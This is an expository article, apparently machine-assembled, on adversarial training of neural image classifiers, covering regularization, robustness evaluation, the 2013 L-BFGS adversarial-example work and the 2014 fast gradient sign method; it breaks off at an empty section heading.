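# Adversarial Training as Data Augmentation, from the First Adversarial-Example Papers to Their Reassessment

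## Background: regularization, data augmentation and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way of training machine-learning models, chiefly neural networks, on inputs that a search procedure has altered to make the model err. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples. The alteration is so small that a human would keep the original label, and the model trains with that label. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, by Bai, Luo and colleagues, traces the idea of training against an adversary to game-theoretic work of 2004 and 2005. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues applied it to deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced a way of producing the examples that takes much less computation.

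Most people now know adversarial training as a defence, but its first advocates presented it largely as data augmentation, meant to improve accuracy on ordinary, unaltered data, with resistance to attack as a further benefit. Much of the later dispute arose because resistance to attack is harder to measure than accuracy on ordinary data.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one of k labels. For an image, x is a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network computes the function through a stack of layers with adjustable parameters θ, most of them weights on the connections between units. The last layer typically gives a probability for each label, and the classifier returns the most probable one.

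The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over a set of labelled examples by using the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, ∂L/∂θ, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. The training algorithm moves the parameters a small step against that gradient, computes a new gradient on other examples, and repeats.

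One can also hold the parameters fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input. The resulting gradient, ∂L/∂x, has one entry per input value and shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss on that image. The backward pass that computes ∂L/∂θ can also produce ∂L/∂x with little extra computation. Most methods for finding adversarial examples use this input gradient.

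Three image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. In its "permutation invariant" version, the network may not use the layout of the pixels, so it would do equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same fixed order. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. The version of ImageNet that most papers use has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

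Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong of the examples held back from training. Only test error indicates how well the network will do on new data. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, that had a training error of 0% and a test error of 1.64%. A network that fits its training examples much better than new ones has overfitted.

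### Regularization

A regularizer is anything in training that narrows the gap between training error and test error. The classic kind adds a penalty to the loss. Weight decay, for example, penalizes large weights. Szegedy and colleagues added λ Σᵢ wᵢ² / k for each layer, where the wᵢ are the layer's connection weights, k is its number of units and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Large weights let the output change sharply between nearby inputs, so the penalty favours smoother functions.

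A regularizer can narrow the gap between training and test error without improving the model. With λ = 0.0001, a linear classifier in the same experiments had 6.7% training error and 7.4% test error. With λ = 1 the gap vanished, but the errors rose to 21.2% and 20%. A regularizer is useful only if it lowers test error, so papers on the subject tune λ and compare test errors.

Dropout instead sets a random subset of the network's units to zero at each training step, often half of those in a layer, so that no unit can depend on the presence of particular others. At test time all units are active, and their outputs or weights are scaled to compensate. By 2013 dropout was a strong standard regularizer, and any new method had to show a gain over it.

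### Data augmentation, and noise as a gradient penalty

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, with the same labels, to the training data. A handwritten 3 shifted two pixels to the left is still a 3, and a network trained on shifted copies is less able to memorize the exact position of each stroke. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) lists changes of illumination and orientation, and cropping, among the usual alterations for images. Each relies on what a person knows about the task, and can produce wrong labels where that knowledge doesn't hold. For example, a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Shifting an image also requires knowing which pixels are neighbours, so it isn't allowed in the permutation-invariant version of MNIST.

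Random noise needs no such knowledge, and it has the clearest theory. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what it does to the loss. Take a network with a single output f(x), a target value t and the squared loss ½(f(x) − t)². Add to the input a random vector ξ whose entries have mean zero, variance η² and no correlation with one another, as with ordinary Gaussian noise. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

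f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢ ξⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Now put this into the loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero, and so do products of two different entries, while each ξᵢ² averages to η². Up to order η², this leaves

½(f(x) − t)² + (η²/2) [ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f(x) − t) Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ]

The first sum in the bracket is the squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The second multiplies the curvature of the output by the network's error; it can be negative without limit, which makes it a poor thing to minimize directly. Bishop showed that it drops out where it matters. At the minimum, a sufficiently flexible network returns the average target for each input, up to a correction of order η². The error f(x) − t then averages to almost nothing, and the curvature term contributes only at order η⁴. Training with small noise therefore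 comes to the same thing as training without noise on the loss

½(f(x) − t)² + (η²/2) Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

averaged over the data. This is a regularizer in the same sense as weight decay, except that it penalizes steepness in the input directly. Jacobsen and colleagues reach the same penalty by a shorter route, assuming that the network fits every training point, so that f(x) − t is close to zero each time. Bishop needed only the average error at each input to vanish, a weaker condition that allows for noisy labels.

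The result holds only for small noise and a flexible network, at the minimum of the loss, and Bishop derived it for large datasets. The penalty applies to the slope of the network's output, not the slope of its loss. For cross-entropy, Bishop found a similar penalty with each squared derivative multiplied by 1/(f(1 − f)), so a given slope of the output is penalized more where the network is confident. Within these limits, augmentation and regularization are two descriptions of one procedure. Bishop's *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* recommended regularization over training with noise for most practical applications.

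Szegedy and colleagues criticized the usual augmentations because the altered copies of an image closely resemble one another and come from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of what the network has already learned. They proposed alterations that adapt to the model's current weaknesses, and compared this to hard-negative mining in computer vision. Hard-negative mining finds training examples, or parts of them, to which the current model gives a low probability when it should give a high one. The model is then trained again with more emphasis on these examples.

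### Perturbation size, clean error and adversarial error

The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered input and the original. Its size can be measured by the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), which is ordinary Euclidean length, or by the max norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single input value. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Changing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 for both.

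ε is the limit on the max norm. With ε = 0.1, each pixel may change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, independently of the others. On colour images researchers usually set tighter limits, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The limit is a rough stand-in for the requirement that a human would still give the image the same label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the max norm in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* but called fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

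Clean error is the error rate on unmodified test inputs. Adversarial error is the error rate on test inputs that a named attack has perturbed within a stated limit. Many papers report the complements, clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel to MNIST training images, their network with two hidden layers of 100 units classified them all correctly. At a standard deviation of 0.3, it misclassified 5%. Perturbations computed for that network made it misclassify every image, with an average root-mean-square change of only 0.058 per pixel. Nearly all small changes are harmless to such a network, so random noise is very unlikely to produce the harmful ones, which an optimizer can find easily.

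### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

The worst that an adversary can do to one input, within the limit, is the solution of a maximization problem:

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is called the inner maximization because it sits inside a minimization in Mądry and colleagues' formulation of adversarial training. The outer problem is to choose θ to minimize the average of this maximum over the data.

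A neural network's loss has many local peaks as a function of δ, and no known method finds the highest one efficiently on large networks, so every practical attack is an approximation. The fast gradient sign method of 2014 takes a single step using one input gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

If an attack finds a perturbation that the model misclassifies, the question is settled for that input. If it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. So for any attack A on a given test set,

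adversarial error under A ≤ error under the worst allowed perturbations

and nothing in the left-hand number reveals how far it lies below the right-hand one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the contrast with ordinary testing in statistical terms. The average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new data, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The loss under a particular attack misses the true worst-case loss in one direction only, and always flatters the model.

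For small networks, the exact error under the worst allowed perturbations can be computed and compared with the error an attack finds. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expressed the question of whether any allowed perturbation changes the label as a system of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, which a solver can decide exactly. One of the MNIST networks it tested, trained for robustness at ε = 0.4, had a clean error of 26.13%. The error was 39.22% under PGD, a strong attack, but the exact figure was 48.98%, so PGD had missed vulnerable inputs making up almost a tenth of the test set. For a network of the same design at ε = 0.1, the PGD error was 4.11% and the exact error 4.38%. The gap can therefore be negligible or large, and its size is unknown for networks too big for exact methods.

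Measured robustness also depends on how many steps the attack takes. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that PGD typically needed three steps to cause an error on an undefended ImageNet network, but some images required thousands. An evaluation that stops after ten steps counts those images as robust.

Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the target model, including its architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbations on another model and applies them to the target, where they often still work, but usually less well. The CIFAR-10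 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of test images correctly under white-box PGD and more than 64% under transfer attacks. Uesato and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model's accuracy hardly changed under a transfer attack although its true accuracy under the worst perturbations was 0%. Accuracy under a transfer attack alone can therefore greatly overstate a model's robustness.

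Researchers have misjudged many models in this way. The PixelDefend defence kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation, but less than 10% under the stronger attack that Uesato and colleagues ran. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial remedy, which is to build a modified version of the defence that has adversarial examples by construction and run the original attack on it. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure against the real defence is not evidence of robustness.

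Measuring robustness reliably remains an open problem. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that a high score on AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the most common public ranking, may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the evaluation alone cannot distinguish the two. Rankings also depend on the perturbation limit, ε. When they varied the L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

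## 2013: training on adversarial examples found by L-BFGS

People fooled classifiers on purpose well before 2013. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, date the first publication on such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the emails' text. Lowd and Meek soon did the same. Biggio and colleagues later used gradients to attack several kinds of model, including a neural network, and tried the attack on MNIST digits. According to Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, a person could easily pick out the altered digits. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter the label, and found one too small to see for every image they tried on every network they studied.

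### The search for the smallest perturbation

Given a classifier f and an image x of m pixel values, the attacker chooses a wrong label l and looks for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first condition requires the network to return the chosen label, and the second keeps every pixel within the valid range. The problem is to find the smallest perturbation that meets both conditions, so it has no ε. The inner maximization instead fixes a limit ε on the perturbation's size and finds the highest loss within it.

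A label changes abruptly from one value to another, so the first condition provides no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a loss term and minimized

c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is low when the network gives the wrong label l a high probability, and c sets the weight on distortion. If c is very large, the optimizer leaves the image alone and the label doesn't change. If c is very small, the optimizer perturbs the image more than necessary, making the network more certain of l than it needs to be. The useful value lies in between, where the network only just returns l.

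Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they searched for the minimum c that gives the wrong label. This doesn't fit the printed formula, in which a smaller c only penalizes distortion less. It would fit if c multiplied the loss, as it does in Tabacof and Valle's *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner still multiplied the distance by c, but they squared the distance and described the search as looking for the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

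Tabacof and Valle also wrote the search out as an algorithm. It starts with a tiny constant on the loss term and doubles it until the optimizer returns an image with the label l. It then runs a binary search between a constant that fails and one that succeeds, stopping when the interval is negligible. Each trial starts from the best perturbation found so far.

Each trial runs the optimizer L-BFGS. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope of the function at the current point, while L-BFGS also estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over its last few steps, so it usually needs fewer steps. The box-constrained variant keeps each input value within set bounds. There were 784 input values for MNIST and 146,523 for the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked. They allowed up to 150 iterations per trial, so ten trials could take 1,500 iterations for a single image. Each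 iteration computes at least one gradient, whereas the fast gradient sign method of 2014 needs only one gradient per image.

Even so, L-BFGS finds only an approximate answer. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss and a fixed target label, the function to be minimized is convex, meaning it has a single valley, and an optimizer that goes downhill will reach the bottom. A network with hidden layers gives a function with many valleys. L-BFGS settles in one of them, and a closer adversarial example may lie in another, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the true smallest distances.

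Tabacof and Valle showed that finding the closest adversarial example is a non-convex problem even for a linear classifier if any wrong label is allowed. Solving it would mean repeating the search for each wrong label, which they considered too much computation for datasets with hundreds of classes.

### How the perturbations differ from noise

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for an MNIST image is the L2 norm divided by 28. They recorded the average distortion at which a model got every training image wrong. It was 0.065 for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and 0.086 for a classifier that used the internal features of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

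For linear classifiers, the distance to adversarial examples rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14 as the weight decay λ increased from 0.0001 to 0.01 and then 1, but the classifier with λ = 1 misread a fifth of the clean digits.

On AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image.

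Random noise could be far larger than an adversarial perturbation and still do less harm. For example, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, the full range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

They then tested whether perturbations computed for one model would fool another. The table gives the error rates of three networks on MNIST training images perturbed for various models. The networks made almost no errors on the clean versions of these images (0.57% for the autoencoder and none for the other two), so nearly all the errors in the table come from the perturbations.

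| Perturbation computed for | Average distortion | Error, 100-unit network | Error, 200-unit network | Error, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, λ = 0.0001 | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear classifier, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear classifier, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
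| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (Gaussian noise) | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| None (Gaussian noise) | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

The fairest comparison is between perturbations of equal size. At a distortion of 0.1, perturbations made for a linear classifier fooled the 100-unit network on more than a third of the images, while noise never fooled it. But transfer was uneven. Much of the strongest transfer came from the largest perturbations, and perturbations made for the 100-unit network fooled the similar 200-unit network only 6.6% of the time.

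The linear classifiers also served as targets, but their raw error rates can overstate transfer. The classifier with λ = 0.01 misclassified 11.7% of the images perturbed for the λ = 0.0001 classifier, but it also misclassified 10% of the clean images.

A second experiment tested whether the perturbations depended on the particular training images. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network, the same size as one of these, on the second half. All three had a clean test error of about 2%. They then perturbed the test images to fool the first network, with an average distortion of 0.062. The other network trained on the first half misclassified 26.2% of these images, and the network trained on the second half misclassified 5.9%. When they scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1,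 these error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Noise of that size left all three networks with error rates below 3%.

The harmful directions are thus partly shared between networks, even those trained on entirely different images, although the effect is much weaker there. Szegedy and colleagues took this as a reason to expect that training on adversarial examples would help. A perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to reveal something that networks of this kind don't learn from the ordinary training data. If it exploited only an accident of one network's training, training on it would do little more than correct that accident.

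### "Pockets", and augmentation that follows the model

A network with a test error below 2% has generalized well, yet for almost every test image there is an indistinguishable one that it misclassifies. Many learning methods assume that a model that classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify all images very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that this assumption fails for deep networks.

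"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images and compares them to the rational numbers. There is a rational number arbitrarily close to any point on the number line, but a number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being rational. In the same way, adversarial examples could lie next to nearly every test image and still almost never appear in a test set.

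This picture was the basis of their case for augmentation that adapts to the model. Randomly altered copies of an image rarely land in a pocket, however many one makes. An optimizer searches for one directly, and because it works on the current network, it finds new pockets after the network has learned to handle the old ones. They modeled this approach on hard-negative mining, which selects hard examples from existing data, whereas the optimizer constructs them.

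The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally right, because the rational numbers fill no region. A network's output probabilities vary continuously with the input, so if the wrong label is clearly the most probable at some point, it is also the most probable in a small region around it.

Tabacof and Valle tested how large the adversarial regions are. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers (two on MNIST and one on ImageNet), added random noise to each image 100 times, and recorded the labels. Moving the images entirely out of the adversarial regions took noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation, especially on ImageNet. They concluded that adversarial images are not isolated points, although the labels around them were less stable than those around the clean originals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow,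 Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the pocket explanation outright and attributed adversarial examples to linearity instead.

However this dispute is resolved, the case for adaptive augmentation requires only that harmful perturbations are rare among random ones and that an optimizer can find them. The measurements support both claims.

### Training on a changing pool

The procedure adds a search for adversarial examples to ordinary training:

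1. Run the L-BFGS search against the current network and collect the results in a pool.
2. Mix the pool into the original training set, and train the network on both.
3. Keep replacing a random part of the pool with new examples, computed for the network as it now is.
4. Do the same for the output of each layer, and use the examples made at a layer to train all the layers above it.

Replacing only part of the pool saves computation, since a completely new set would need a full search for every example. It also keeps some older examples in the mixture, so the network continues to train on its earlier weaknesses.

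The fourth step extends the method from images to hidden layers. A hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers h, one per unit, and the layers above it, written g, turn h into a label. The search looks for a small r such that g(h + r) is a wrong label. The altered list h + r need not correspond to any image, and a person can't look at it and confirm that the label still holds. Calling this data augmentation may stretch the term, because the copies are of the network's internal description of an image.

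Szegedy and colleagues called the use of layer outputs "subtle, but essential", which suggests that perturbing the input alone did not produce the gain. They said examples for the higher layers seemed more useful than those for the input or lower layers, but they gave no error rates for the separate layers, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, describe the 2013 scheme as alternating between layers, each of which trains on a pool made from the layers before it. They considered it cumbersome for networks of five to ten layers and infeasible for even moderately deep ones. Their version avoids the search by storing the sign of the gradient at each layer from the previous batch of images and adding a small multiple of it to that layer's values for the next batch.

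They tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG, a deep convolutional network that was 89.4% accurate without perturbations. Perturbing only the lowest layers gave 89.5%, and extending the perturbations upward in stages gave 89.62%, 90.24%, 91.1% and 91.3%. This agrees with the 2013 remark about higher layers but isn't a clean test of it, because each stage kept the perturbations of the layers below, so the total amount of perturbation also increased. Goodfellow and his co-authors had found in 2014 that the benefit of perturbing hidden layers varied with the type of unit.

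Szegedy and colleagues report one result for their procedure, a test error below 1.2% on MNIST for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They say a network of this size gets 1.6% with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with carefully applied dropout.

The comparison with dropout is more informative than the one with weight decay alone. Dropout also disturbs the hidden layers during training, but at random, so it is the closest thing in the experiment to a control for the search. The improvement over dropout, from 1.3% to 1.2% error, amounts to about ten of MNIST's 10,000 test images. With that many images, the sampling error of a 1.2% error rate is about 0.11 percentage points, roughly the size of the gap. Testing all the networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this suggests, but Szegedy and colleagues don't say how many networks they trained or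 how much the results varied. The improvement of 0.4 points over weight decay alone is much harder to attribute to chance. There is thus fairly good evidence that the procedure regularized this network, but only weak evidence that it did so better than dropout.

Szegedy and colleagues described the experiments as preliminary. They had no MNIST results for convolutional networks. They also didn't report the size of the pool, the share they replaced each time or the proportion of adversarial to clean examples, all of which another group would need to repeat the work. Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, later wrote that the procedure had regularized a network "somewhat" but had never been shown to improve on dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark. They attributed this partly to the amount of computation L-BFGS required, which made extensive experiments difficult.

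All of these figures are for clean error. Szegedy and colleagues do not report the trained network's adversarial error or the distortion needed to fool it. They could have measured that distortion by running the L-BFGS search again on the trained network, then compared it with the 0.058 for an ordinary network of the same size. Some later accounts overlook this omission. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, for instance, credit the 2013 paper with showing that training on adversarial examples makes a network resistant to them.

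The statistician Cosma Shalizi was more careful when he presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. In his slides, later published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he accepted that the networks did better after this training, but wondered whether it was merely "shifting around the adversarial examples". A lower clean error doesn't rule this out, because training could improve accuracy by removing the perturbations in the pool while others just as small took their place.

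### Bounds on how far each layer can stretch a perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues also examined instability without running an attack. For each layer φₖ they looked for a number Lₖ such that, for any two inputs x and x′ to the layer,

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x′)‖ ≤ Lₖ ‖x − x′‖

The Lipschitz constant Lₖ limits how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Many layers multiply their input by a weight matrix W, add a constant and set negative results to zero. The last two operations never increase a difference, so Lₖ can be the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

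For AlexNet, these bounds were 20 for the first convolutional layer, between 7 and 11 for the other four, and between 3 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. The first layer might thus make a perturbation up to 20 times as long. Multiplying all eight bounds gives a limit of about 5.6 million for the whole network.

This suggests another way to regularize a network, by adding a penalty on each layer's largest singular value to the loss. The penalty needs no adversarial examples, and if the product of the bounds became small enough, no small perturbation could change the output much. Szegedy and colleagues do not report training a network this way.

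Large bounds prove much less than small ones would, because the product is reached only if each layer's output lies in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and a real network may never come near it. Shalizi objected in his notes that a Lipschitz constant describes a function over its whole domain, while adversarial examples concern its behaviour close to particular images. He suspected a simpler cause, that the training images leave large gaps between them where nothing in ordinary training requires the network to behave smoothly.

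## 2014: the linearity explanation and the one-gradient attack

Szegedy and his co-authors suspected that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are highly nonlinear. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are instead too linear, and that a linear function of many inputs is easy to fool. This argument led them to an attack that needs only a single gradient.

### Many small changes that add up

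Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier shouldn't change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. A linear classifier with enough inputs can change its answer anyway.

Such a classifier computes a score w·x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, plus a constant, and picks the label from the sign of the result. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η = Σᵢ wᵢηᵢ. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, no term of this sum can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and a term reaches that value when ηᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). The max norm limits each input separately, so all the terms can reach their maximum at once. The largest possible change is therefore

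w·η = ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however many inputs there are, while the change in the score can grow in proportion to n.

Suppose a classifier for MNIST digits has 784 inputs and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 0.25, the score can shift by 0.25 × 0.01 × 784 = 1.96. In logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two labels, that shift is enough to overturn a decision made with 87% confidence.

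If the signs are random instead, each pixel moves up or down by 0.25, independently and with equal probability. This noise has the same max norm and L2 norm as the adversarial perturbation. Each term of the sum is now either 0.0025 or −0.0025, so the average shift is zero. The variances add up to 784 × 0.0025² = 0.0049, which gives a standard deviation of 0.07. The adversarial shift is 28 times this standard deviation, and 28 is the square root of 784. For other weights the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which equals √n when all the weights have the same size and is smaller otherwise.

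The probability that the noise produces even half the adversarial shift is less than 1 in 10⁴². About half the time, the noise moves the score in the harmless direction, which makes the example easier. Shifts in the two directions cancel on average, as the first-order terms do in Bishop's expansion. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore considered random noise a very inefficient way to prevent adversarial examples, and described adversarial training as searching the noisy copies of an image for the few that are hard.

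The calculation also means that "pockets" aren't needed to explain adversarial examples. A linear classifier gives the wrong label everywhere beyond a flat boundary, which is half of the whole space. Random noise still almost never gets there, because in 784 dimensions hardly any random direction points much towards the boundary.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are designed to be nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, which follow an S-shaped curve, work best on the nearly straight middle part.

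If the loss is close to linear around an image x, then for a small perturbation δ

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·g, with g = ∂L/∂x

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so maximizing this expression means maximizing δ·g. That is the problem just solved, with g in the place of w, and the answer is

δ = ε·sign(∂L/∂x)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It raises the linearized loss by ε‖g‖₁, and no perturbation within the max-norm limit raises it further. (Under an L2 limit the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself.)

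For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. With labels y = ±1 and a constant b, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which rises as y(w·x + b) falls. The worst perturbation is therefore the one that lowers y(w·x + b) most, −yε·sign(w), which is the FGSM step for any ε. This guarantee fails with three or more labels, even without hidden layers, because the gradient then mixes the weight vectors of all the labels according to their current probabilities, which change as the image changes.

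For a deep network, FGSM uses the gradient at the original input to estimate how the loss changes some distance away. The step is guaranteed to raise the loss only if ε is small enough, and 0.25 may not be. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the network's parameters, so training can reduce it, as happened with the single-step training examined in 2017.

### One gradient per example

If the L-BFGS search takes 1,500 gradients per image, as in the earlier illustration with ten trials, making one adversarial copy of each of the 60,000 MNIST training images requires 90 million gradients, compared with 60,000 for FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues published no gradient count, and an L-BFGS search that stops early would require fewer.

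The difference matters most during training, because the examples go out of date as the network changes. The 2013 pool always held some examples made for earlier versions of the network. With FGSM, a training step can compute the loss on a batch of clean images, get the input gradient from the same backward pass, and then run the network once more on the perturbed copies. This roughly doubles the computation of an ordinary step, and every adversarial example is made for the network's current parameters. Using the same illustrative figures, FGSM would need 6 million attack gradients over 100 passes through MNIST, compared with 9 billion for L-BFGS.

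### The evidence for linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a range of models that had no adversarial training:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
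| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not reported |
| RBF network (no hidden layers) | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On clean digits, the logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% and the generative model 0.88%, so the attack caused nearly all of their errors under attack. The results for the generative model and the average of twelve networks also count against the rival ideas that learning to model the images themselves would protect a classifier and that averaging would cancel out individual networks' mistakes.

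The MNIST perturbations are large. Goodfellow and colleagues defended ε = 0.25 by arguing that each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. But FGSM changes every pixel by 0.25, while the L-BFGS search had fooled small MNIST networks on every image with an average root-mean-square change of about 0.06. The error rates show that one step in the gradient's direction is enough at about four times that distortion, but not that FGSM finds the closest adversarial example or comes near it. An ImageNet demonstration with GoogLeNet comes closer to the imperceptible changes of 2013, using an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers.

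More direct evidence came from a single image of a 4. Goodfellow and colleagues moved it along the FGSM direction and plotted the logits, the scores a network computes for each label before it turns them into probabilities. The logits were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the wrong classifications were stable over a wide range of ε. Some of this was inevitable because a maxout network is built from pieces that are linear in the input. The informative result is that the pieces were long enough for the slope at the original image to remain a useful guide much further out. This also counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, at least for this image.

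They then tried to explain why different models give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They hypothesized that all such models resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and ran them through two shallow models: softmax regression, which is linear up to its final step, and an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular stored points. Among the examples that both models got wrong, softmax regression gave the same label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3% of the time.

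If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, independent models would agree about 11% of the time. But some digits look more alike than others, so one would expect any two reasonable classifiers to agree more often than that. The 30-point gap between softmax regression and the RBF network is better evidence for a shared linear component than either figure alone. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linearity explained a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

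The RBF network was also the least confident when wrong, which fits the theory, although the attack still fooled it on more than half the digits. The network generalizes poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with enough of this kind of nonlinearity to resist the attack, all of them had high training error. They suggested a tension between making models easy to train and making them hard to fool.

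None of this shows that linearity is the only cause. FGSM succeeds whenever the loss rises enough along one direction, even if it rises along a curve, and a perfectly linear model with a shallow slope would withstand the attack. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still infers linearity from FGSM damage, measuring how linear a network is by how much accuracy it loses under the attack. The drop in accuracy also depends on how steep the network is and how far its images lie from the boundary, so it is an uncertain measure of linearity.

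### The boundary-tilting objection

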